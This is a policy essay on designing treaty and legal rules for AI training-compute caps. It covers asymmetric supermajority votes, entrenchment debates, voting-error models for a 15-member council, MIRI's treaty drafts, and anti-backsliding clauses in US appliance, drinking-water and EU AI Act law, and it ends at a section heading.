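An asymmetric vote does little about this, because requiring two-thirds to raise the cap doesn't make the cap easier to lower. If the students' pattern carried over, a proposal to lower it would still need the support of about 60% of members on a neutral ballot to get half the votes in the real one.

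Anchoring on the old number matters less than failing to vote. Suppose a body revises its cap every year but moves it only three-quarters of the way, measured in powers of ten, from the old level to the correct one. The cap settles at about 1.4 times the correct level after each revision if the annual efficiency gain is threefold, and about 2.2 times if it is tenfold. If the body instead leaves a correct cap alone for two years, the cap ends up 9 times too loose with the threefold gain and 100 times too loose with the tenfold gain. The remedy for a cap is scheduled tightening. Leaving a reporting threshold unchanged, by contrast, widens the law's reach as training budgets grow.

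### Whether the voting rule counts the losses twice

If the body's 30 members do judge proposals on their merits, and all accept that L is 99 times B, each votes to raise the cap only if their own estimate of p is below 1%. Their votes already account for the unequal losses, so a two-thirds requirement accounts for them a second time.

The size of the error depends on how much the members disagree. Suppose about two-thirds of their estimates lie within a factor of ten of the middle one. Under a simple majority, the cap goes up when the middle estimate is below 1%. Under a two-thirds rule, 20 members must have estimates below 1%, which requires the middle estimate to be below roughly 0.4%. A 0.4% limit would be right if the loss were 250 times the benefit, which no member believes. If the estimates were closer together, the two rules would give more similar results.

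This objection seems correct for a body that deliberates well, but it requires members to learn from one another before they vote. Suppose 16 of 30 equally well-informed members put the probability of harm at 0.1% and the other 14 put it at 5%. The average is 2.4%, well over the 1% limit. A simple majority would still raise the cap, because the result depends only on how many members are below the limit, not on how far the others are above it. A two-thirds rule would block the increase. The rule would be unnecessary if members had discussed the question thoroughly and moved towards the average before voting.

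Uncertainty by itself is therefore a poor reason for an asymmetric vote, since p already includes it. Asymmetry is justified when members are likely to make errors that favour relaxing. Short-sightedness can cause such errors. A minister who expects to leave office in two years might give the later losses only a fifth of their true weight. The minister would then treat a loss of 99B as 19.8B and accept a probability of harm of up to 4.8%. If all members discount later losses this way and their estimates are as scattered as before, a two-thirds vote lowers the effective limit to about 2%, which corrects part of the bias.

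Lobbying can have the same effect, because developers would get much of the benefit of a higher cap while the losses would fall on everyone. The members may foresee this. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) gives the example of closing American military bases. Every member of Congress may agree that some bases have to close and that an outside body should pick them, but still expect to give in to local voters. They may all be better off if they commit themselves beforehand. States that want a strict cap now but expect to give in once their own companies complain are in much the same position.

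Making a cap harder to relax than to tighten corrects members' bias only if that bias favours relaxing. After a frightening accident, members might overestimate the danger for a year or two. A rule that lets a simple majority lower the cap but requires two-thirds to restore it would then preserve their overreaction. A drafter who wants such a rule should be able to name the bias it corrects and explain why that bias will usually favour relaxing.

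### What the entrenchment debate adds

Legal scholars have debated a similar problem called entrenchment, the practice of making a law harder to repeal than an ordinary law. The traditional American view is that one legislature may not bind the next. Posner and Vermeule think courts and scholars should abandon this rule. Their example is a statute that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may lift the ban. A simple majority could first repeal the two-thirds clause and then lift the ban, so they would also require a two-thirds majority to repeal the clause. A supermajority clause in a compute treaty needs the same protection.

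Posner and Vermeule respond to the charge that entrenchment lets the past rule the present by arguing that all legislation does this to some extent. Suppose the earlier legislature had instead torn up the park's smooth paths and laid gravel. A later majority that wanted bicycles would have to pay to replace it. Posner and Vermeule see no reason to allow the gravel and forbid the two-thirds clause, since both make it harder for a later majority to get what it wants. They make the same argument about sunset clauses, which they call the mirror image of entrenchment. A later legislature can't keep a law with a sunset clause by doing nothing, just as it can't end an entrenched law by an ordinary vote.

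If a majority raises a compute cap for one year, and during that year a developer trains and publishes a dangerous model, the majority has bound its successors more firmly than any voting rule could. Levinson and Sachs call obstacles to change that don't come from formal rules "functional entrenchment," and ask how to distinguish them from ordinary democratic politics. If both formal and functional entrenchment are unavoidable, a supermajority rule can't be rejected just because it restrains future majorities, since letting a simple majority relax a cap may allow something that restrains them more.

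However, this defence of entrenchment applies in either direction. A legislature friendly to developers could use it to justify requiring a two-thirds vote to lower a cap. Posner and Vermeule suggest that the best voting rule varies by subject, depending on how hard it is to reach agreement and the risk that a majority will exploit a minority. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* criticizes the tendency of writers on the subject to start by assuming that either stability or democracy should take priority.

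Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) offer drafters a more useful test in *Symmetric Entrenchment*. They argue that a measure should generally be hard to repeal only if it also needed a supermajority to pass. This is a middle way between forbidding all entrenchment and letting a bare majority entrench whatever it likes. The supermajority requirement improves the quality of the measure, which compensates for the danger of making it hard to change. Without that requirement, a legislature may only be protecting its current preferences from its successors.

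Rappaport and McGinnis's principle suggests that raising a cap should take only as large a majority as adopting it did. A rule that lowers a cap by simple majority and raises it by two-thirds fails this test, because it lets a simple majority adopt a cap that only two-thirds can raise. Under the principle, if two-thirds of the members agreed on a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a simple majority later lowered it to 3 × 10^23, a simple majority could restore the cap to 10^24, but raising it further would still take two-thirds.

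Members could then tighten quickly in response to a warning without being stuck with the result, and the level they had broadly agreed on would keep its protection. But efficiency gains loosen a fixed FLOP limit over time, so the treaty would have to use effective compute to define the level that a simple majority may restore. After two years at a threefold annual gain, that level would be about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so even the emergency cap of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would be looser than the original agreement.

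## Setting the vote needed to relax a threshold

A drafter who wants a cap to be harder to raise than to lower has to decide how large a majority to require for raising it. A larger majority blocks more of the dangerous increases but also more of the harmless ones, and each extra vote required adds less safety than the one before.

Take a council of 15 members voting on whether to raise a cap. If the increase would be unsafe, each member wrongly approves it with probability 0.4. If it would be safe, each approves it with probability 0.7. The members decide independently of one another. The chance that at least k of them approve is then

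P(k) = Σ C(15, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(15 − i), summed from i = k to i = 15,

where p is 0.4 or 0.7 and C(15, i) is the number of ways to pick i members out of 15.

| Votes needed | Members who can block | Unsafe increase passes | Safe increase passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 8 | 21.3% | 95.0% |
| 9 (three-fifths) | 7 | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 6 | 3.4% | 72.2% |
| 11 | 5 | 0.9% | 51.5% |
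| 12 (four-fifths) | 4 | 0.2% | 29.7% |

Raising the required vote from 8 to 10 blocks 18 more of every hundred unsafe increases, but also 23 more of every hundred safe ones. Most people worried about catastrophe would accept that. Raising it from 10 to 12 blocks only 3 more of every hundred unsafe increases and 42 more of every hundred safe ones.

The best requirement depends on how large the loss from an unsafe increase is compared with the benefit of a safe one, and on how often proposals are unsafe. If the loss is again 99 times the benefit, the best requirement is 9 votes when one proposal in a hundred is unsafe, 10 when one in twenty is, 11 when one in ten is, and 12 when half are. The requirement rises by only three votes as the share of unsafe proposals grows fiftyfold, so a drafter can get close without knowing that share accurately.

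These error rates assume that members vote only on whether the increase is safe and that the voting rule accounts for the unequal losses. Members who weigh the losses themselves will approve less often. Suppose they approve unsafe increases with probability 0.1 and safe ones with probability 0.5. A simple majority would then pass an unsafe increase about three times in 100,000 and a safe one half the time. Requiring 10 votes would pass only 15% of safe increases and prevent almost no additional unsafe ones. This is the double counting described earlier, and a drafter can reduce it by stating whether members must decide if the increase is safe or if it is worth the risk.

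Members can also vote again on a defeated proposal. If they voted afresh on the same unsafe increase every year for five years, it would pass at least once 70% of the time with a requirement of 8 votes, 16% with 10 and 1% with 12. A safe increase would pass at least once 83% of the time even with a requirement of 12. With repeated votes, a high requirement would therefore often delay safe increases instead of blocking them. However, the same members looking at the same evidence will mostly vote the same way again, so later votes raise the chance of passage much less than these figures imply. A rule that lets a defeated increase return only with new test results would make the second vote more informative.

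### When members make the same mistake

Requiring a large majority filters out errors only if different members make different errors. Lobbying makes shared errors more likely because one campaign can reach every government on the council at once.

Suppose developers campaign for half of the unsafe increases. Each member approves with probability 0.7 during a campaign and 0.1 otherwise. The average probability is still 0.4, but the results are much worse.

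| Votes needed | Unsafe increase passes, independent errors | Unsafe increase passes, with campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.3% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 36.1% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 14.8% |

During a campaign, members vote on an unsafe increase the same way they would on a safe one, so no voting requirement can block one more often than the other. In the extreme case where all 15 members copy one another, an unsafe increase passes 40% of the time even if the rule requires unanimity.

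A higher requirement still helps against developers who win over particular members. If five of the 15 will vote for any increase and the other ten judge as before, an unsafe increase passes 83% of the time at 8 votes, 37% at 10 and 5% at 12. But the council with independent members and a requirement of 10 votes does better than either lobbied council with 12. Making members more independent, for instance by giving each its own technical advisers, may therefore help more than adding two votes to the requirement.

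### Two MIRI drafts with very different votes

MIRI has published two treaty drafts, and neither uses an asymmetric vote. One accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft's voting rules are in *Article III*, on the book's website. The other is the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues, the source of the 10^24 FLOP cap discussed so far.

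| | September 2025 treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 members | United States and China; can expand |
| Decision rule | Majority of those present and voting | Consensus |
| Fewest members who can raise a cap, if all present vote | 6 | 2 |
| Fewest members who can block a change | 6, by staying away | 1 |
| Emergency change | 30 days, then majority approval | 30 days, then approval by both |
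| Changing the voting rule | All parties must accept | Both council members must agree |

In the September treaty, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on the treaty's council but no veto. The treaty's parties elect the other ten members for two-year terms. The council tries to reach consensus first and, if it has failed after 24 hours, decides by a majority of members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can raise or lower a cap. If "present and voting" excludes members who abstain, as it does in the UN General Assembly, four votes would be enough when ten members are present and three abstain.

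Low attendance does not make the council more likely to err if the absences are random. With the error rates used above, requiring six votes out of ten passes 17% of unsafe increases and 85% of safe ones, which is slightly stricter than requiring a simple majority of all 15 members. Low attendance is a risk if the absent members are the ones who would have objected, which a 24-hour deadline makes more likely. A drafter can remove that risk by requiring a share of all members instead of those present.

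The quorum also lets six members block a vote by staying away, because the remaining nine can't hold one. Six members could likewise block an increase under a rule that required ten votes out of 15, so a determined minority already has close to the blocking power that a two-thirds rule would give it. But a boycott can block lowering a cap as well as raising one, and it also stops the council from approving inspections.

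Appointing or recalling the Director-General, who heads the technical secretariat, takes two-thirds of the council, so the treaty protects the official's job better than it protects the cap. The Director-General also proposes threshold changes, and the treaty describes no procedure for council members to propose their own. If that means they can't, a Director-General who opposed any increase could keep one off the agenda for a four-year term, unless two-thirds of the council voted for a recall. One who favoured developers could keep a reduction off the agenda in the same way. Under *Article XIII* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, tests on new models inform whether the thresholds need revising in either direction, but the draft gives no guidance on which direction to favour.

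Adding an asymmetric voting rule later would be much harder than changing a cap. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV* treats new voting procedures as treaty amendments. A third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and then all of them must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, silence counts as acceptance, but a single party can defeat it by objecting within 90 days. A drafter who wants a two-thirds vote for raising the cap therefore has to put it in the original text.

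### Whether consensus resists pressure to relax

Scher and colleagues gave the decision to the United States and China because any agreement needs both countries, and because an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent. That is probably more realistic than the September design, in which six smaller states could impose a cap on both. Scher and colleagues also claim that requiring consensus makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds".

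Requiring two members to agree is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If each government independently approves an unsafe increase with probability 0.4 and a safe one with probability 0.7, the increase passes 16% of the time when unsafe and 49% when safe. Requiring 9, 10 or 11 votes in the council of 15 would pass unsafe increases less often and safe ones more often, because more members judge each proposal. A superpower with a large technical staff might make fewer errors than the average council member. But both governments have leading AI companies that would gain from a higher cap, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

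The bigger problem is that requiring consensus also protects a cap that has become too high. Efficiency gains loosen a fixed cap over time, so a government that wants it looser only has to veto every reduction. Consensus therefore favours countries that want to relax the cap, even though every country has equal power to block a change in either direction.

Scher and colleagues' claim therefore depends heavily on the agreement's limits on algorithm research. The double veto protects the cap if those limits stop the drift, but otherwise it preserves only its numerical value. Expanding the council makes this worse, since each new member also gets a veto. If five members each independently approve a necessary reduction with probability 0.7, it passes only 17% of the time.

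The agreement may allow an easier route, but its wording is inconsistent. Article III lets the technical body "propose" changes to definitions, while Articles IV and XIV let it change thresholds itself, subject to each country's veto. If a change stands until a country vetoes it, the technical body could lower the cap while both governments stayed silent. If a change needs the governments' approval, it would fail if they stayed silent. This difference could matter more than the number of votes. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues want technical details to be quick to change and major revisions to face a high bar. They also worry that overzealous actors could impose restrictions with little benefit, so they don't seem to have intended the procedure to favour tightening.

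### The thirty-day emergency power

Both drafts give the Director-General an emergency power to change a threshold for 30 days without the council's approval. Under the September treaty, a majority can keep an emergency reduction in place after that. The November agreement requires consensus, so either country can end the reduction by withholding approval, and the emergency power only delays a veto by a month.

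Each country has a general right to veto the technical body's decisions, but the text leaves unclear whether this covers an emergency change during its first 30 days. If it does, a government that dislikes a reduction can cancel it on the first day. If it doesn't, an appointed official can bind both superpowers for a month. If ordinary changes stand until somebody vetoes them, an emergency change would be harder to keep than an ordinary one because it needs positive approval. A Director-General who wanted a lasting reduction would then do better to use the ordinary procedure. Neither draft addresses whether the Director-General may reissue the same change when it lapses, which could make the temporary power permanent.

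Under both drafts, the power can be used to raise a threshold as well as lower it. A temporary reduction is fairly harmless because of the 30-day limit, since a developer can pause a training run and resume it later. A temporary increase is more dangerous, because about 39,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, and the model would still exist after the old cap returned. In the November agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve that run, which reduces the danger.

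A drafter can let the Director-General lower thresholds in an emergency but not raise them. An emergency might call for a model larger than the cap allows, for instance to defend against an illegal one. The November agreement's exemptions for particular training runs could already cover such a model, and they are safer than raising the cap for everyone.

### What supermajorities have done to state taxes

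The whaling and ozone treaties also require supermajorities, but for changes in both directions. The closest tested example of an asymmetric vote is in American state legislatures, some of which need a supermajority to raise taxes but only a simple majority to cut them. Raising taxes in these states corresponds to raising a compute cap, because each is the change that the voting rule makes harder.

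*Designing the Tax Supermajority Requirement* (Appleby, 2021) counts 13 states whose constitutions apply a supermajority rule to most taxes. Three require three-fifths, eight require two-thirds, and Arkansas and Oklahoma require three-quarters. *Policy Basics*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, counts 16 states when it includes those whose rules cover only some taxes.

Simple comparisons of states with and without supermajority rules for raising taxes give conflicting results. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours the rules, found that taxes as a share of personal income rose five times faster from 1980 to 1996 in states without them. It also notes that Arizona raised taxes eight times in the nine years before it adopted its rule in 1992, then cut them five years in a row. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes the rules, finds that states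 with and without them tend to have similar tax levels. Neither comparison can show what the rules did, because the states differed beforehand. If voters who dislike taxes are more likely to adopt a supermajority rule, their taxes might have stayed low without it.

Knight (2000), in *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases*, argues instead that a simple comparison of states would understate how much a supermajority rule lowers taxes. In his model, legislatures under a party that favours taxes adopt the rule to limit the majority party's control of the agenda, so states inclined towards high taxes would be the most likely to have it.

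Knight tried to remove the bias in two ways. First, he used fixed effects, which remove each state's lasting characteristics, including a stable attitude to taxes, so the estimate comes from changes within a state. Second, he used instruments, which are variables that affect whether a state has the rule but should not otherwise affect its taxes. His instruments measured how hard each state's constitution is to amend. A state with an easily amended constitution is more likely to have the rule, for reasons that may have little to do with its voters' views on tax.

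According to Appleby, states with and without the rule had nearly identical effective tax rates before these corrections. With the corrections, Knight estimates that the rule lowers the rate by 8% to 23%, so a state that would otherwise have taken 6% of its residents' income would take between 4.6% and 5.5%.

That is a large effect, but it depends on disputed assumptions. Appleby objects that Knight used the party in power when a state adopted the rule to judge whether the state favoured taxes. Voters might have imposed the rule because they opposed that government, which would make the state hostile to taxes and reverse the bias. Party labels are also an unreliable guide over such long periods, since Arkansas adopted its rule in 1934 and Mississippi in 1890. The instruments also have a weakness, because an easily amended constitution may contain other limits that hold taxes down. Jordan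 and Hoffman, in *The Revenue Impact of State Legislative Supermajority Voting Requirements*, report that 30 states limited their revenue or spending in early 2006, 14 of them by constitutional amendment.

Appleby reports that Jordan and Hoffman found no effect on revenue growth. Appleby also reviews a study by Lee that compared California with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states built to resemble California before it adopted the rule. The tax burden fell immediately after adoption, but the effect weakened over time. *How Do US States Navigate Supermajority Tax Rules Over Time?* summarises a study of many states in which the rules restrained tax increases at first but lost their influence after about a decade.

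The rules do seem to restrain tax increases for some years, though nobody has measured well by how much. The fading of this effect after a decade might not matter for a compute cap, because on the earlier estimates a cap that tracks capability stays enforceable for only one to four years unless research limits slow the drift. If research limits do slow it, and the treaty has to last for decades, the fading is a serious concern.

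Appleby's review also covers work by Heckelman and Dougherty, who found that supermajority rules limit narrow taxes, which fall on a small group, but not broad ones. Raising the requirement from two-thirds to three-quarters limited narrow taxes further and still had no significant effect on broad ones. This is far from conclusive, because their broad taxes did not include income taxes. A simple explanation would be that a supermajority rule works best when a small group has a strong reason to organise a blocking minority. The people whom a higher compute cap would endanger are numerous and mostly unorganised, so if the pattern carries over, requiring extra votes may protect a cap less than the 15-member example suggests.

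The General Accounting Office, the auditor for the US Congress, found that states with broad rules raised taxes less often but by larger amounts. This could be worse for a compute cap than for a tax, because a council that seldom has the votes to raise its cap may make one large increase when it does and lose the chance to learn from small ones. A drafter could limit the size of any single increase, say to a factor of two.

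All these studies measure whether supermajority requirements reduce tax increases. None measures whether they block bad increases more often than good ones, which is the question that matters for a cap.

### How states define a tax increase

The states' experience is clearer on how to write the rule. Appleby describes Arizona's rule as covering new taxes, higher rates, most fees and the removal of exemptions. It doesn't cover revenue growth from inflation and rising property values, because that growth happens without legislation. A rule requiring a two-thirds vote to raise a compute cap has the same gap, because efficiency gains loosen the cap without a vote.

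Arkansas has a much narrower rule. Its courts apply it only to taxes that the state already levied in 1934, and they do not count removing an exemption as a rate increase. Similarly, a clause that protects "the cap of 10^24 FLOP" might not cover a separate cap for reinforcement learning that a later council added. A drafter should define an increase by its effect, so that a new exemption or a looser counting rule needs the same vote as a higher number.

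The voting rule is also less secure in an ordinary statute than in a constitution, because a simple majority can repeal the statute and a court could strike it down. In 2013 Washington's supreme court struck down a statutory supermajority requirement because a statute can't override the voting rules in the state constitution.

### Asymmetries in AI bills

No enacted AI law or published model bill appears to require more votes to relax a compute threshold than to tighten it. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), which would create a federal office to license advanced AI systems, comes fairly close to a different asymmetry, in how thresholds are reviewed. According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section review of the bill by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the head of the office would have to review the thresholds for "high-concern" systems by 1 September each year and fix any that are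 not adequate. Mowshowitz objected that the test should be symmetrical and ask whether each threshold is both adequate and necessary.

His objection seems right if "adequate" means strict enough. An official who only has to ask each year whether a threshold is strict enough will find reasons to tighten it and never has to look for reasons to relax it. But the asymmetry is weak, because the head of the office decides alone, without a vote, and could argue that a threshold that catches harmless systems is also inadequate. The asymmetry also seems not to apply to the bill's compute threshold. By Mowshowitz's account, 10^24 FLOP initially marks the start of the "medium-concern" tier, where developers register their plans and test each month. A system moves up to the high-concern tier, which requires permits, based on its capabilities.

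Miotti's treaty still has the clearest asymmetry, because it requires compelling evidence of safety before anyone lifts the cap. It provides for a review conference at least once a year, but it has no voting rule for changing the thresholds and leaves the agency that would adjust them to later negotiations. A drafter who wants an asymmetric vote will therefore have to write it without a model from AI law. For a council of 15, a workable clause might let eight members lower the cap but require ten to raise it, regardless of how many attend.

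## Legal floors and the evidence required to relax

A legal floor denies the body that sets a cap the power to adopt some increases, even by unanimous vote, whereas a voting rule allows any increase that gets enough votes. Congress has written such floors into U.S. energy and environmental law for decades, usually as anti-backsliding clauses, and lawsuits over them show where the wording tends to fail.

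An anti-backsliding clause needs a baseline, a way to compare a new standard's strictness with that baseline, and a ban on anything weaker. Some clauses also list exceptions. The Clean Water Act, for example, allows a weaker discharge permit if new information would have justified one from the start, or if the original permit contained a technical mistake. Revised test methods don't count as new information, so a polluter can't get a looser limit just because the regulator measures differently.

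The ban is the easy part to write. These four laws handle the harder parts differently.

| Law | Baseline | Measure of strictness | Who can still go below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US appliance law | The last published standard | Energy or water use | Congress |
| US Safe Drinking Water Act | The existing regulation | Protection of health | Congress |
| EU AI Act, list of high-risk uses | The existing level of protection | Overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights | The EU's Parliament and Council |
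| California's 2020 privacy initiative | The law the voters passed | The law's stated purpose | The voters |

### Air conditioners and the date a floor takes effect

Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act in 1975 and in 1978 told the Department of Energy (DOE) to set mandatory efficiency standards for appliances. DOE missed its deadlines and then decided that nine types of appliance needed no standards. After a court rejected DOE's reasoning, Congress wrote specific standards into the law in 1987 and added a clause to stop DOE from weakening them.

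Under 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), which Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) quotes in full, the Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard" that lets a covered product use more energy or, for a few products such as showerheads and toilets, more water. A stricter standard must be technologically feasible and economically justified, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* notes that the law gives seven factors for judging the economic justification.

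The baseline was the issue in the Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), a case that environmental groups, consumer groups and ten states brought against DOE. On 22 January 2001, just after a change of president, DOE published a new standard for central air conditioners that required a seasonal efficiency rating, which measures cooling delivered per unit of electricity, of 13. Manufacturers had until January 2006 to comply, and until then only had to meet the rating of about 10 set by Congress. Eleven days after publication, DOE postponed the rule's effective date. It suspended the rule indefinitely in April and replaced the required rating with 12 in May 2002.

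A unit rated 12 uses about 8% more electricity than one rated 13 for the same cooling, but 17% less than one rated 10. DOE had therefore relaxed the standard compared with the rule it had published, but tightened it compared with the rule manufacturers were following.

DOE argued that the published rule had never become the baseline, because DOE had suspended it before it took effect. It also issued a definition under which the clause would protect a standard only after its effective date had passed and DOE had finished any reconsideration. The Second Circuit rejected both and held that the clause applies from publication. Under DOE's definition, the agency could have avoided the clause indefinitely by postponing or reconsidering a standard. The judges also noted that changing an effective date can amount to amending or rescinding the standard.

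A compute treaty should settle both points in its text. The clause should protect a cap from the day the body publishes it, and postponing the cap's start date should count as raising it. This would also protect mistakes. A body that published a cap of 10^22 FLOP when it meant 10^23 could not correct it. Under the appliance law, anyone harmed by a new standard has 60 days to challenge it in an appeals court. A treaty could give the body the same 60 days to correct errors of arithmetic or drafting, but not to reconsider its policy.

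### Attempts to weaken appliance standards since 2025

In May 2025 DOE proposed to rescind many of its standards and withdraw its findings that certain products belong in the programme. *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) describes the department as still considering cutbacks. Legal Planet argues that the proposals violate the anti-backsliding clause.

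That reading seems to fit the clause's purpose, since it would be odd if DOE could not lower a standard by 1% but could abolish it. But the clause bans a weaker "amended standard" for a "covered product", so a lawyer could argue that a rescission doesn't prescribe an amended standard, and that a product removed from the programme is no longer a covered one. The Second Circuit refused to read the clause in a way that would make it useless, but courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow its decision. As with a voting rule, a drafter can avoid the argument by defining a relaxation by its effect, so that the ban also covers repeals and changes in coverage.

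Opponents of the standards have made more progress in the courts. In November 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld DOE's 2023 standards for home furnaces and commercial water heaters. Gas associations asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and in April 2026 the government told the justices that it now agreed with part of the associations' case. On 8 June the Supreme Court set aside the ruling and told the lower court to reconsider it in light of the government's new position, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards*. In August an appeals court in New Orleans voided the standards for stoves and ovens because DOE had bypassed public comment procedures, as KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens* reported.

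The clause restrains the Secretary of Energy but not the courts, so an administration barred from weakening a standard can still stop defending it when somebody else sues. A treaty could reduce this risk by letting any member state defend a cap before the tribunal, even if the body that adopted the cap no longer wants to.

The clause also cannot make DOE enforce the standards that remain. Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* found little public evidence of enforcement for 14 months, until the department sued an air conditioner company in March 2026.

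### Drinking water limits and the procedural route around a floor

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, a regulation's strictness depends on its effect on people's health. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review each drinking water regulation at least every six years, and any revision must "maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons". EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) cites a 2003 case in which the court accepted the agency's reading of this clause, which is that a revised limit must preserve the protection the current limit actually provides.

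PFAS are industrial chemicals, called "forever chemicals" because they persist for so long. In April 2024 EPA limited two of them, PFOA and PFOS, to 4 parts per trillion each. It also limited three others to 10 parts per trillion each and set a combined limit for mixtures, which covered a sixth. In May 2026, under a new administration, EPA proposed to keep the limits on PFOA and PFOS and rescind the rest.

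EPA's argument about the other chemicals is procedural, and it did not claim that they had turned out to be safer. EPA now reads the law as requiring it to take public comment on whether to regulate a chemical, make a final decision, and only then take comment on a proposed limit. In 2023, it combined the two rounds of comment for these chemicals. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Proposes Two New Rulemakings Set to Shape Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026) suggests that EPA may have chosen this argument to strengthen its defense against a challenge under the anti-backsliding clause. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign group that wants to keep the limits, claims in *Trump EPA guts landmark PFAS tap water protections* (2026) that the plan still "almost certainly runs afoul" of the clause.

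EPA's own figures make it hard to argue that the rescission maintains protection. The agency estimates that removing the limit on one of the chemicals, PFHxS, would save $11.6 million a year and give up about $6.7 million in expected benefits, apart from effects it could not quantify. If the clause applies, the savings don't matter, so EPA's case depends on whether a limit adopted by the wrong procedure can serve as a baseline.

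Water utilities had already challenged the 2024 rule when, in September 2025, EPA asked the Washington appeals court to strike down the limits the agency no longer wanted. In January 2026 the judges refused, because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action". On 19 March they also refused to put that part of the case on hold while EPA worked on its repeal, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Bid To Partially Vacate PFAS Drinking Water Rule* suggests that the January order may reflect scepticism about using a lawsuit to do what the statute may not let the agency do itself.

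The court heard the full case on 18 September. The judges repeatedly asked what harm the combined procedure had done, since the challengers had still been able to comment. EPA conceded that it had taken the steps in the wrong order for some of the chemicals. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits*, the PFOA and PFOS limits will probably survive, but the others probably will not.

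If the other PFAS limits are removed, a compute cap that a body tightens in a hurry may also be fragile, because an omitted step can give a later government grounds to remove it. One remedy is to keep an improperly adopted cap in force for a few months while the body completes the missing step, although a body could then skip a step deliberately and still get a lower cap for those months. Requiring more steps, however, can delay tightening. Vargas (2026), in *EPA's Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS*, warns that the proposal could slow future drinking water rules. Delay would do more damage to a compute cap than to a PFAS limit, because the cap effectively loosens while the body consults.

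EPA has also proposed extending water systems' deadline for meeting the PFOA and PFOS limits from 2029 to 2031. The limits would stay at 4 parts per trillion, but some people would drink water that exceeds them for two more years. The Second Circuit's point about effective dates suggests that the delay could count as a relaxation, although the court was interpreting a different law.

### What the EU AI Act protects

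The EU AI Act also has floors, but they cover its list of high-risk uses. An AI system that screens job applicants, for example, has to meet requirements on data quality and human oversight, among other things, because hiring is on the list. Article 7 lets the European Commission change the list by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block.

To add a use, the Commission must show that the use belongs to an area already on the list and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection in EU law.

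These tests leave a gap. Suppose the Commission could score risk from 0 to 10, that anything above 2 is significant, and that the listed uses score at least 5. A new use that scores 3 or 4 can't join the list, but a listed use whose score falls to 3 or 4 can't leave it. The Commission would have to keep regulating one use and leave an equally risky one alone. The gap keeps the list from changing with every new study, and a compute treaty could include one for the same reason. But the gap makes both additions and removals harder, so the asymmetry comes mainly from the additional test for removals.

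Article 6 contains a similar rule for exemptions. A system on the high-risk list is exempt from the requirements if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission may add such an exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete one if there is such evidence that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. The same standard of evidence therefore allows the Commission to relax the rules but requires it to tighten them. No change to the exemptions may lower the overall level of protection that the Act provides.

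The requirements in Articles 6 and 7 apply only to the exemptions and the list, not to the compute threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, but it doesn't require the Commission to maintain the level of protection. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold to 10^26 on the ground that 10^25 is no longer near the frontier, using the same procedure as it would to lower the threshold to 10^24.

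The floors also bind only the Commission, since the Parliament and the Council can still amend the Act, as they did in 2026.

A sentence added to Article 51, modelled on Article 6, could protect the threshold by forbidding any amendment that lowers the overall level of protection. The word "overall" might let the Commission raise the threshold if it strengthened the duties on the models that remained above it, which could be a sensible trade. It would also give the Commission's lawyers plenty of room to argue that an amendment complies, since there is no agreed way to compare, for example, extra testing of ten models with no testing of fifty others.

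### California's purpose test

California's voters approved a privacy law by initiative in 2020. Under the state constitution, the legislature can amend a voter-approved initiative only if voters approve the change or the initiative itself allows it. The privacy initiative allows amendments by a simple majority of each house, with the governor's signature, if they are consistent with the law's purpose and further it. The legislature can therefore strengthen privacy protections itself but needs the voters' approval to weaken them.

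Unlike an anti-backsliding clause, this allows a restriction to be relaxed, but only with the consent of whoever imposed it. A compute treaty could let the council lower a cap but allow only a conference of all the member states to raise it. That seems better than a pure ratchet when nobody knows the correct level for the cap, although the conference has to meet often enough to make raising it a practical option.

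The strictness of a purpose test depends on the law's stated purpose. The privacy initiative's stated purpose is to strengthen consumer privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation", so supporters of a weakening amendment can claim that it serves part of that purpose. If a treaty's stated purpose included both safety and the benefits of AI, states could make the same claim whenever they asked for a higher cap. A drafter who wants a strict test should name a single purpose and address the benefits separately.

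California's frontier AI law has no such protection. The legislature passed it as an ordinary statute and can raise its threshold of 10^26 FLOP by an ordinary vote.

### A floor written in FLOP

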